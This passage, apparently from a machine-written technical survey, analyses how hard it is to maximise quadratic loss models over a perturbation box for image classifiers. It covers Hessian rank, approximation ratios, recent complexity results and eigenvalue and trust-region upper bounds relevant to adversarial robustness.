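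(Usₙ − T)² + Σ (Usᵢ − Usᵢ₋₁ − aᵢxᵢ)² + Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ),

where s₀ = 0 and all variables lie between 0 and 1. As in Murty and Kabadi's proof, the minimum is zero exactly when subset sum has a solution. Each xᵢ then records whether aᵢ is in the sum, and sᵢ is the running total divided by U. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 with target 8, the running totals are 3/14, 8/14 and 8/14. The groups {sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ, xᵢ} show that the treewidth is at most two.

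The running totals explain why the Boolean problem is different. A continuous variable can carry a number with many digits from one group to the next, while a sign carries only one bit. This simple version of the proof needs large coefficients, so it doesn't show whether the problem is easier with small ones. The full proof keeps the coefficients small by adding bit by bit, which shows that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning hard even when every number in the input is small.

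The hardness depends on negative diagonal entries of H. Without them the corner lemma applies, and bounded treewidth is enough. Del Pia and Khajavirad also give a polynomial-time algorithm for mixtures. Call a coordinate "continuous" if its diagonal entry is negative and "binary" otherwise. The algorithm needs three conditions:

- The graph of binary coordinates has treewidth of order log d, and each of its connected pieces touches the continuous part through at most order log d coordinates.
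- Each connected piece of the continuous part is easy to solve by itself, for every possible gradient.
- The block of H that couples the two parts has bounded rank.

If only a fixed number of diagonal entries are negative, the last two conditions hold automatically. The forest result does not extend to higher-order Taylor expansions. Del Pia and Khajavirad prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard for polynomials of degree four, even when the interaction graph is a single path.

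| Structure of H | Exact method | Three-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| No positive eigenvalue | Concave maximisation | Fails: eigenvalues 2 and 0.73 |
| Nonnegative diagonal, couplings nonnegative after flips | Minimum cut | Fails: three negative couplings in a triangle |
| Small fixed rank | Enumeration of zonotope faces | No saving: full rank |
| Forest | Dynamic programming, O(d²) | Fails: a triangle is a cycle |
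| Nonnegative diagonal, bounded treewidth | Boolean dynamic programming | Passes: treewidth 2 |

An instance that fails every test may still be easy, for instance because a semidefinite relaxation happens to be exact.

### The Hessian of a classifier

An image classifier's output usually depends on nearly every pixel, so its interaction graph is likely to be dense, and checking for a forest or small treewidth is of little use. Checking the rank is more promising, as the formula for H shows.

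Let f₁, …, f_K be the logits, the scores that the network assigns to the K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities pₖ = exp(fₖ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Let yₖ be 1 for the correct class c and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = −ln p_c = −f_c + ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Its gradient with respect to the input is

g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇fₖ = Jᵀ(p − y),

where J is the K × d matrix whose k-th row is the gradient of fₖ. To differentiate again, apply the product rule to (pₖ − yₖ)∇fₖ. The gradient of pₖ is Σⱼ Sₖⱼ∇fⱼ with S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The result is

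H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²fₖ.

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss, and the second from the curvature of the network itself.

For any vector v, vᵀSv = Σ pₖvₖ² − (Σ pₖvₖ)² is the variance of a random variable that takes the value vₖ with probability pₖ. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the vₖ are equal, because softmax probabilities are all positive. So S is positive semidefinite with rank K − 1, and JᵀSJ is positive semidefinite with rank at most K − 1.

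In a ReLU network the second term vanishes at almost every input, which leaves H = JᵀSJ. Yao, Gholami and colleagues proved in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) that the rank of this Hessian is about K. Singla and colleagues derived the exact formula, which also makes H easy to compute with. They applied it to a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs, with 150,528 input coordinates and 1,000 classes. By working with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix instead of H, they computed all of H's nonzero eigenvalues and their eigenvectors in about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card.

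The formula describes only the linear piece of the network that contains x, and the box may span many pieces. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) therefore estimated curvature from the change in the gradient over a finite step. A matrix estimated this way also reflects changes in the gradient where pieces meet, so it need not be positive semidefinite.

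### Two classes: a closed form

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. Let w be the gradient of the correct logit minus the other one, and p the probability of the correct class. For a locally linear network, the quadratic model is

q(δ) = ℓ(x) + r(wᵀδ) + ½u(wᵀδ)²,

where r = −(1 − p) and u = p(1 − p) are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logit difference. The perturbation enters only through the single number wᵀδ, which can take any value between −ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₁. Since u is positive, the parabola opens upwards and its maximum is at the end where r(wᵀδ) is positive. The largest possible increase in the quadratic model is therefore

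ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ½ε²u‖w‖₁²,

the formula of Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*. The perturbation that attains it is the fast gradient sign step. Including the Hessian therefore changes the estimate of the damage but not the attack.

For p = 0.9, ‖w‖₁ = 50 and ε = 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the loss starts at 0.105. The linear term adds 0.157 and the quadratic term 0.111, for a total of 0.373. If the network is linear across the whole box, the true worst-case loss is 0.427 and occurs at the same perturbation that maximises the quadratic. One can then skip the quadratic model and evaluate the loss at that perturbation.

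### More classes: polynomial and useless

With K classes, the quadratic model of a ReLU network is a convex function of K − 1 logit differences. The gradient term depends only on these differences too, because g = Jᵀ(p − y) and the entries of p − y sum to zero. As δ ranges over the box, the logit differences fill a zonotope in K − 1 dimensions, and a convex function attains its maximum over the zonotope at a vertex. Each vertex comes from a sign step along some weighted combination of the logit gradients, so an exact algorithm only has to try these steps.

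A zonotope in K − 1 dimensions has at most on the order of d^(K − 2) vertices. Maximising the quadratic model of a ReLU network therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed number of classes, and the hardness of maximising convex quadratics applies only if the number of classes can grow. The table gives the largest possible number of vertices for a CIFAR-10-sized image (d = 3,072).

| Classes | Dimension | Vertices to check |
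|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6,144 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.4 million |
| 5 | 4 | 9.7 billion |
| 10 | 9 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the growth rate d^(K − 2) is 3072⁸, or about 10²⁸. The exact number of vertices is smaller by a constant factor, but checking them all at a billion per second would still take about 12 million years. The general method of Hladík and colleagues, which does not exploit convexity, would require solving on the order of 3072¹⁹, or about 10⁶⁶, linear programs.

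Confident predictions may come close to the two-class case. Singla and colleagues prove that if the predicted class has probability near 1 and there are many classes, H is approximately rank one, with its eigenvector parallel to the gradient. If the approximation were exact, the fast gradient sign step would again maximise the quadratic model. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they found that including the Hessian had little effect on which pixels looked important when confidence was high, but could have a large effect when confidence was low.

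The approximation is less useful than it sounds for bounding a maximum. The proof assumes the remaining probability is spread evenly, so each of the other classes has a small probability η. Then S has one eigenvalue of about Kη and K − 2 eigenvalues of about η. The large one dominates in the proof because the eigenvalues are squared. Without squaring, the small ones add up to almost as much as the large one, so an upper bound cannot simply discard them.

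Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how closely the gradient aligns with the direction of largest curvature on CIFAR-10. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The attack results are consistent with these measurements. With ε = 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%, so one sign step was nearly as effective as 20. The fine-tuned network also had much less curvature overall, which would narrow the gap even without better alignment.

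### Smooth activations

With smooth activations, the second term of H returns. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* gives

∇²f = W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁,

where σ″ is the activation's second derivative and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit adds curvature of either sign along its own weight vector. The rank can therefore reach the number of hidden units, and the limit of K − 1 no longer holds. The factor pₖ − yₖ in H is negative for the correct class and positive for the others, which mixes the signs further.

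High confidence does not remove this term. When the network is confident and right, S and p − y both shrink in proportion to 1 − p_c, so neither term of H comes to dominate. When it is confident and wrong, S approaches zero but p − y does not, and H approaches the Hessian of the predicted class's logit minus the Hessian of the correct class's logit.

Measurements at the decision boundary, where two classes are equally likely, are evidence that H is indefinite. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, computed the boundary's curvatures near 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found both positive and negative values at every boundary point. (A ReLU network's boundary is flat at almost every point.) An earlier study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), also found both signs, with a skew towards negative curvature.

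The formula for H connects these curvatures of the boundary to the curvature of the loss. Suppose all classes except c and the competing class j have negligible probability. For a perturbation δ along the boundary, the logit difference does not change to first order, so JᵀSJ contributes nothing and δᵀHδ = ½δᵀ∇²(fⱼ − f_c)δ. This has the same sign as the boundary's curvature in that direction, up to a fixed sign convention. If the boundary's curvature is positive in some directions and negative in others, H has eigenvalues of both signs.

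For a smooth network, then, H is likely to be indefinite, dense and of high rank, so none of the exact methods applies. It may still have only a few large eigenvalues, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found among 3,072 when averaging over 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Keeping only those gives a low-rank approximation to H and an estimate of the maximum, but not an upper bound. A corner of the box has squared length dε², so even a small positive eigenvalue λ that the estimate leaves out could add as much as ½λdε².

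## How close a fast algorithm can get to the maximum

When no exact method applies, a polynomial-time algorithm can still guarantee a fraction of the maximum. It has approximation ratio α if, on every instance of a given kind, it finds a value at least α times the maximum. The best known ratio is 0.878 for maximum cut, but for indefinite quadratics in general it shrinks towards zero as the number of coordinates grows.

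The algorithms behind these ratios all start from the same semidefinite relaxation, which replaces each sign sᵢ with a unit vector vᵢ and each product sᵢsⱼ with the inner product vᵢ·vⱼ. Its optimum U is an upper bound on the true maximum. The algorithms then round the vectors back to signs, and the rounded value is provably at least αU, where α is the ratio. The true maximum is at least as large as the rounded value, so U is at most 1/α times the true maximum. This limit on how loose the upper bound can be matters more to a defender than the rounded point does.

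### Maximum cut

Goemans and Williamson's 1995 algorithm draws a random hyperplane through the origin and sets sᵢ = 1 if vᵢ lies on one side and sᵢ = −1 if it lies on the other. If vᵢ and vⱼ form an angle θ, the hyperplane separates them with probability θ/π, so an edge of weight w adds wθ/π to the expected cut. The same edge adds w(1 − cos θ)/2 to U. Its contribution to the expected cut is always at least 0.878 times its contribution to U, with the worst case near θ = 134°, so the expected cut is at least 0.878U.

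In the three-variable example, the best vectors lie in a plane. The angle between v₁ and v₂ is 151.0°, and v₃ forms an angle of 104.5° with each of them. The cosines are −7/8 and −1/4, so

U = 2 · (1 + 7/8)/2 + 2 · (1 + 1/4)/2 = 3.125,

against a true maximum cut of 3. A random hyperplane separates vertices 1 and 2 with probability 151.0/180 = 0.84 and then yields the maximum cut. Otherwise it yields the cut of weight 2. A few draws are almost certain to find the maximum, but the upper bound stays at 3.125 however many draws one makes.

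The attacker wants to maximise f, which is related to the cut by C = (4 + f)/2. The same vectors give f an upper bound of 2 · 3.125 − 4 = 2.25, and its true maximum is 2. The true maximum is 89% of the bound for f, compared with 96% for the cut. The absolute error in f is twice as large, and f lacks the constant 2 that raises the cut's ratio.

In larger graphs this effect can make the guarantee useless for f. The complete graph on 100 vertices has 4,950 edges of weight 1, and its maximum cut contains 2,500 of them, which gives f = 50. A cut of 2,197 edges satisfies the 0.878 guarantee but gives f = −556, while leaving the input unchanged gives f = 0. The guarantee provides no useful bound on f whenever the maximum cut is below 57% of the total weight, because the guaranteed cut is then less than the half that random signs cut on average.

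### Positive semidefinite Hessians

For a convex quadratic without a gradient term, the random hyperplane guarantees 2/π, or about 0.637, as Yurii Nesterov proved in 1998. The expected product of two rounded signs is

E[sᵢsⱼ] = 1 − 2θ/π = (2/π) arcsin(vᵢ·vⱼ).

Let X be the matrix of inner products vᵢ·vⱼ, and let arcsin(X) be the matrix obtained by applying the arcsine to each entry. The Taylor series of arcsin(t) − t has no negative coefficients, and raising each entry of a positive semidefinite matrix to a positive integer power leaves the matrix positive semidefinite. So arcsin(X) − X is positive semidefinite. If H is positive semidefinite, replacing X by arcsin(X) cannot lower Σ HᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, so the expected value of the rounded quadratic is at least (2/π)U.

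With a gradient term, the ratio applies to heights above the lowest point that the quadratic would reach without the box. For a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, this point cannot be far down. In terms of the change z in the logits, the quadratic model rises by (p − y)ᵀz + ½zᵀSz. Its minimum over all z occurs when the correct logit alone rises by 1/p_c, and equals −(1 − p_c)/(2p_c). With p_c = 0.9 this is a fall of 0.056. If the largest rise over the box is 0.27, as in the two-class example, the relaxation gives at most

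(π/2)(0.27 + 0.056) − 0.056 ≈ 0.46.

For these networks, the relaxation has a constant-factor guarantee for any number of classes, although finding the exact maximum for ten classes is infeasible. Briët, Regev and Saket proved in 2015 that guaranteeing more than a 2/π fraction of the maximum is NP-hard for positive semidefinite matrices.

### Bipartite forms

Suppose the coordinates split into two groups and H couples only coordinates from different groups. The quadratic is then Σ aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ, with signs xᵢ for one group and yⱼ for the other. The coefficients can be positive or negative, so the argument for positive semidefinite matrices no longer applies. Grothendieck's inequality, from 1953, implies that replacing the signs by unit vectors uᵢ and wⱼ raises the maximum by at most a factor K_G that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1977 that K_G is below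 1.783, which guarantees at least 0.561 of the maximum.

The arcsine in the expected product distorts large inner products more than small ones, and when the coefficients have both signs, these distortions can add up. Krivine's proof compensates in advance by constructing new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c uᵢ·wⱼ), where c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. Rounding with a random hyperplane then gives an expected product of exactly (2c/π)uᵢ·wⱼ, so every term shrinks by the same factor, about 0.561. The method does not extend to a general H because it transforms the two groups of vectors differently, and a coordinate coupled to others in its own group would need both transformations at once.

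### General indefinite quadratics

Without such structure, the best known guarantee falls as 1/log d. A short argument in the style of Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky (1999) proves it, here for ε = 1 and without a gradient term:

1. Solve the relaxation with vectors of length at most 1, and collect them as the rows of a matrix V.
2. Rotate the axes so that VᵀHV is diagonal. This leaves the inner products unchanged.
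3. Choose a random sign for each axis, collect the signs in a vector ζ, and set δ = Vζ. Since VᵀHV has no cross terms and every squared sign is 1, ½δᵀHδ equals U exactly, whichever signs come up.
4. Check how far δ leaves the box. Each δᵢ is a randomly signed sum whose squared terms add up to at most 1, so |δᵢ| exceeds t with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2). If t² is slightly above 2 ln(2d), some choice of signs keeps all d coordinates within t.
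5. Divide δ by t. The point is now in the box, and its value is U/t².

The guaranteed share is therefore about 1/(2 ln 2d). For 3,072 coordinates this is 1/17.4, so the relaxation could in principle be about 17 times the maximum. Including a gradient term adds only one coordinate, and the diagonal entries of H may have either sign.

Charikar and Wirth showed in 2004 that the loss depends on how much the terms cancel. If a graph's maximum cut contains a share ½ + η of the total weight, their algorithm finds a cut with a share of ½ plus a term of order η/log(1/η). The logarithm is large only when η is small, and the 0.878 guarantee is useless for such η.

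Grothendieck's inequality gives a related test. Let M⁺ be the largest rise of the quadratic over the box and M⁻ its largest fall. The identity

xᵀHy = aᵀHa − bᵀHb, with a = (x + y)/2 and b = (x − y)/2,

shows that ½xᵀHy is at most M⁺ + M⁻ for all x and y in the box. The bipartite version of the relaxation includes the original one, so U ≤ 1.783(M⁺ + M⁻). A large overshoot is therefore possible only when the quadratic can fall much further than it can rise.

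Arora, Berger and colleagues (2005), in *On non-approximability for quadratic programs*, report that the relaxation's worst overshoot for a matrix with zero diagonal is of order log n, where n is the number of variables. They also proved that, for some constant γ > 0, a fast algorithm that always came within a factor (log n)^γ of the maximum would make every problem in NP solvable in quasi-polynomial time, meaning time n raised to a power of log n. Previously, researchers knew only that coming within a factor better than 13/11 was NP-hard. Because γ may be small, a large gap remains between what algorithms achieve and what this theorem rules out.

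### The Unique Games theorem

Most of the matching hardness results used to depend on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Maximum cut is the case k = 2 in which linked variables must differ. If all the constraints can be satisfied, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and using the constraints to work out the others. The conjecture was that the problem becomes hard when a few constraints may fail. For any small η and κ and a suitable k, it should be NP-hard to distinguish games in which a share 1 − η of the constraints can be satisfied from games in which at most a share κ can.

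An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in a manuscript dated 23 September 2026, which the company released on 6 October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) summarises the proof as a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A separate manuscript proves directly, without the conjecture, that beating the Goemans–Williamson ratio is NP-hard, even on graphs whose edges all have weight 1. The results have been formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports similar direct proofs for all constraint satisfaction problems.

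Several conditional results about quadratics in ±1 variables are now theorems:

- Beating 0.878 for maximum cut is NP-hard. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell had proved this under the conjecture, while the best unconditional result excluded only ratios above 16/17, or 0.941.
- For bipartite forms, exceeding the share 1/K_G is NP-hard. Raghavendra and Steurer had proved this under the conjecture in 2009.
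- For graphs whose maximum cut is a share ½ + η of the total weight, improving on Charikar and Wirth's guarantee by more than a constant factor is NP-hard. Khot and O'Donnell had proved this under the conjecture in 2006. It follows that no constant share of f is achievable in polynomial time unless P = NP, even if every coupling is negative or zero, as in the three-variable example.

Another of the new manuscripts proves that it is NP-hard to approximate, within any constant factor, the smallest number of edges that a cut can leave uncut. The 2/π result was already unconditional, and the conjecture's proof does not close the gap that Arora and colleagues left.

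These theorems limit upper bounds as well as attacks, because the proofs show that even estimating the maximum is hard. The relaxation for maximum cut is never more than 14% too high. If another polynomial-time bound were never more than 13% too high, dividing it by 1.13 would estimate every maximum cut more accurately than the theorem allows. A different bound may still be tighter on a particular graph.

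| Quadratic | Share guaranteed | Relaxation at most | Limit for fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cut, with its constant | 0.878 | 1.14 × maximum | 0.878 |
| Positive semidefinite, no gradient | 0.637 | 1.57 × maximum | 0.637 |
| Bipartite | at least 0.561 | 1.78 × maximum | 1/K_G |
| Any indefinite, d = 3,072 | 0.057 | 17.4 × maximum | of order 1/(log d)^γ |

The limits in the first three rows assume P ≠ NP. The last one assumes that NP has no quasi-polynomial algorithms.

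### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and P versus NP

NP-hardness does not specify how slow an algorithm must be, so researchers use the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. If it is true, maximum cut, and hence the box problem, also needs exponential time.

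In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), times a polynomial. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent algorithm. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a later 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

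The new algorithm has no effect on calculations of practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that the version with the best running time only does exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, since the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

Even in theory, the refutation is of little use for a dense Hessian. A logical circuit can count the edges in a cut with a few gates per edge, so maximum cut with m edges of weight 1 becomes a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to m. The new algorithm is therefore faster than exhaustive search on large enough sparse graphs. But a dense Hessian has about d²/2 couplings, and a running time with an exponent slightly below d² is far worse than trying every corner, which has an exponent of d. The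 refutation also does not contradict the assumption of Arora and colleagues. Fortnow notes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2 to the power n^(o(1)), and the new algorithm is not close to that fast.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) predicted that neither people nor machines would settle it soon. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue for circuits that only add and multiply. Such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof does not carry over to P versus NP (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% when ETH was disproved.

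### A larger radius instead of a smaller value

Guaranteeing a fraction of the maximum is awkward for a classifier, because the attacker has to cross the decision threshold, and a perturbation that achieves half the largest possible change may not change the label. Awasthi and colleagues therefore require the full value but allow the perturbation to leave the box. The two guarantees are equivalent for a quadratic without a gradient term, because multiplying δ by γ multiplies the quadratic's value by γ². A loss of a factor of order log d in value can thus be made up by enlarging the box's radius by a factor of order √(log d).

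Their theorem covers degree-2 threshold classifiers, which output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. For a given input and radius ε, a polynomial-time algorithm does at least one of two things, with a probability as close to 1 as desired:

- it finds an adversarial example within radius Cε√(log d), for some constant C;
- it certifies that no adversarial example exists within radius ε.

The algorithm solves the relaxation with an additional unit vector u₀, which represents the constant 1 and handles the gradient term. If the resulting bound stays on the correct side of the threshold, it certifies the input. Otherwise, the algorithm splits each vector uᵢ into a part along u₀ and a perpendicular part uᵢ′, draws a Gaussian vector ζ, and sets

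δᵢ = uᵢ·u₀ + uᵢ′·ζ.

The expected value of δᵢδⱼ is then uᵢ·uⱼ, so the expected value of the polynomial equals the relaxation's bound. A quadratic polynomial of Gaussians is at least its mean with constant probability, so a few repetitions are enough to reach the bound. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most ε, and the largest of d such coordinates is typically of order ε√(log d). Unlike rounding to signs, this method works for diagonal entries of either sign.

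The theorem leaves some radii undecided, as the three-variable example shows. Suppose a classifier keeps its label as long as f(δ) < 2.1. At radius r, the maximum of f is 2r² and the relaxation's bound is 2.25r², so the relaxation certifies radii below 0.966, while adversarial examples exist only above 1.025. Between these values, for example at radius 1, the input is robust but has no certificate. With thousands of coordinates this range can be much wider. For d = 3,072, √(2 ln 2d) is about 4.2, so an attack that should stay within 8/255 might need changes of about 33/255.

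The same algorithm can train a classifier. If some degree-2 classifier makes no errors within radius ε, Awasthi and colleagues can learn a degree-2 classifier in polynomial time that has a low error rate within a radius smaller by a factor of order √(log d). For linear classifiers the radius need not shrink, because the sign step finds the exact worst case.

They also proved that training cannot avoid the loss in radius. Their reduction places about d² labelled points so that any robust degree-2 classifier must be close to the hard quadratic. A hard quadratic at a single input would not be enough, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would be perfectly robust there. Suppose that approximating quadratics in ±1 variables within a factor A is NP-hard, and that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms. Then it is hard to tell whether some classifier is perfect at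 radius ε or every classifier has more than a small error rate even at a radius smaller by a factor just below √A. The upper and lower results are both the square root of the corresponding factor for quadratics, so closing the remaining gap between (log d)^γ and log d would settle both problems.

### Random matrices

Worst-case theorems concern the hardest matrices, and a Hessian may not be one of them. Random matrices are a useful comparison because their maximum is known precisely. Let W be a symmetric n × n matrix whose off-diagonal entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. For large n, the maximum of sᵀWs over sign vectors s is about 1.526n, which follows from a formula that Giorgio Parisi proposed and Michel Talagrand proved. Physicists know this setup as the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a magnet with random interactions.

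An easy way to find a good sign vector is to take the signs of the eigenvector for W's largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is close to 2, and the resulting value is about (4/π)n, or 1.273n. Andrea Montanari's 2019 algorithm comes within any fixed percentage of the maximum in time roughly proportional to n². It starts at the centre of the cube and takes many small steps, each at right angles to the position reached so far. Parisi's formula determines how far each coordinate moves, so that nearly all of them end close to ±1. The proof assumes that near-optimal sign vectors occur at every degree of similarity to one another, which physicists believe but nobody had proved when the algorithm appeared.

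Certifying the maximum is harder than approaching it. The largest eigenvalue is close to 2 and every sign vector has squared length n, which gives an upper bound of about 2n. The semidefinite relaxation is no better in the limit. Consider the projection onto the space spanned by the eigenvectors for the top 1% of eigenvalues. For a random matrix, its diagonal entries are all close to 0.01, so multiplying it by 100 gives a nearly feasible matrix for the relaxation. The value of that matrix is n times the average of the top eigenvalues, which is close to 2. Using a smaller share than 1% brings the value as close to 2n as one likes. For n = 3,072, the maximum is about 4,690 and both bounds are about 6,140, so they are 31% too high. That is far better than the worst-case factor of 17, but it leaves a gap between the attacker's best value and the defender's bound even though the attack is nearly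 optimal.

There is good evidence that no fast method closes this gap. One can plant a sign vector almost inside the space of the top eigenvectors, which raises the maximum to nearly 2n while leaving the matrix looking random. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein argued in 2019 that any method certifying a bound below 2n for ordinary random matrices would also distinguish them from the planted ones. They showed that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the entries, which cover many known fast algorithms, cannot do this. In 2020, Ghosh and colleagues proved that the bound from the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger semidefinite relaxations, also stays near 2n until the relaxations are far too large to solve. Neither result rules out every polynomial-time algorithm, and NP-hardness does not rule them out for random matrices because it concerns worst cases.

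Sparse random graphs show the same pattern. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) studied graphs in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours, either three or four. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code, to look for graphs that have an unusually large cut but whose eigenvalues resemble those of a random graph. A conjecture of Kunisky and Yu implies that no polynomial-time method can rule out such a cut in a random graph. For four neighbours, the search found a graph with a cut containing 91.1% of the edges, so under the conjecture no such method can certify an upper bound below 91.1% for random graphs. Their own method certifies 91.6%. For three neighbours, the corresponding figures are 94.4% and 95.3%.

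## Upper bounds from a ball: eigenvalues, trust regions and distance penalties

The simplest upper bound lets every term of the quadratic model reach its own limit. The gradient term adds at most ε‖g‖₁, and each product Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ is at most ε²|Hᵢⱼ|, so q rises above ℓ(x) by at most

ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² Σ|Hᵢⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all entries of H. (Negative diagonal entries can only lower q, so one may leave them out.) On the three-variable example this gives ½ · 8 = 4, the same bound as treating the three products of coordinates as unrelated numbers.

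### The eigenvalue bound and the enclosing ball

Eigenvalues take all the couplings into account at once. Every vector δ satisfies δᵀHδ ≤ λmax‖δ‖², where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of H and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length. In the box each δᵢ² is at most ε², so ‖δ‖² is at most dε². Without a gradient term, q therefore rises by at most

½dε²λmax,

or by nothing if λmax is negative. On the example this gives ½ · 3 · 2 = 3.

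This bound is the maximum over the ball of radius √d·ε, the smallest ball that contains the box. Ma and colleagues use the same ball in their regulariser. In the example, the maximiser over the ball is (1.22, −1.22, 0), which lies outside the box. The bound is exact when an eigenvector for λmax points at a corner of the box, so that all its entries have the same absolute value.

In high dimensions the ball is much more permissive than the box. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, each coordinate can move by up to 0.031 in the box, while the ball has radius √3072 · 8/255 = 1.74. That is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, which changes three colour channels by 1 each and so has length √3 = 1.73.

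The eigenvalue bound is therefore poor when the curvature is concentrated in a few coordinates. Suppose H couples only coordinates 1 and 2, with H₁₂ = h > 0 and zeros elsewhere. Then λmax = h and the bound is ½dε²h, but the true maximum over the box is ε²h. The bound is too large by a factor of d/2, which is 1,536 for CIFAR-10. Without a gradient term, the factor never exceeds d, because the box contains the ball of radius ε and the true maximum is at least ½ε²λmax.

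The absolute-sum bound is exact on this two-coordinate Hessian, but it is far too high when many small couplings conflict. For the Gaussian random matrix with n = 3,072, the absolute values sum to about 136,000, which is 29 times the maximum, while the eigenvalue bound is only 31% too high. Both bounds are worth computing so that the smaller can be used.

### The trust-region problem

With a gradient term, adding ε‖g‖₁ to the eigenvalue bound gives a valid upper bound, but it can be loose because a single perturbation may not maximise both terms. The trust-region problem instead maximises the two terms together, gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, over the ball of radius R = √d·ε. Its name comes from optimisation methods that use a quadratic model only within a "trust region" around the current point.

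Take any σ ≥ 0 and add ½σ(R² − ‖δ‖²) to the objective. This quantity is never negative in the ball, so the new function

gᵀδ − ½δᵀ(σI − H)δ + ½σR²

is at least as large as the old one there. It is concave if σ ≥ λmax. If σ is strictly larger than λmax, it peaks at δ = (σI − H)⁻¹g, which yields the upper bound

D(σ) = ½σR² + ½gᵀ(σI − H)⁻¹g.

The number σ is a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of squared length. Any nonnegative σ above λmax gives a valid bound, so an imprecise choice within that range only makes the bound looser.

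Al Daas and Gould (2025), in *Extended-Krylov-subspace methods for trust-region and norm-regularization subproblems*, give the optimality conditions for the equivalent minimisation problem. For maximisation, δ is a solution if some σ satisfies all of the following:

- (σI − H)δ = g;
- σ ≥ λmax and σ ≥ 0;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ R, with equality unless σ = 0.

Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of H and vᵢ the matching unit eigenvectors. When the solution lies on the surface of the ball, the conditions reduce to one equation in one unknown:

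Σ (vᵢᵀg)²/(σ − λᵢ)² = R².

As σ increases from λmax, the left side falls steadily towards zero. If g has a component along the top eigenvector, the left side falls from infinity, so there is exactly one root above λmax and bisection finds it.

If g has no such component, there may be no root. This is called the hard case, and it occurs when we add the gradient g = (0, 0, 1) to the three-variable example. At σ = 2, one solution of (σI − H)δ = g is (−1/6, −1/6, 2/3). Its squared length is only 1/2, whereas R² = 3, and a larger σ would shorten it further. We therefore keep σ = 2 and move from this solution along the top eigenvector (1, −1, 0) until we reach the surface of the ball. The equation still holds at every point along the way. The maximum over the ball is 3⅓, compared with the true maximum of 3 over the box and the bound of 4 from bounding the two terms separately.

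The trust-region bound can also be looser than the separate bounds. With g = (1, −1, 0), parallel to the top eigenvector, it gives 5.45 and the separate bounds give 5, while the true maximum is 4. The ball lets the gradient term grow to √d·ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length, and this is always at least ε‖g‖₁.

### Why the ball leaves no gap

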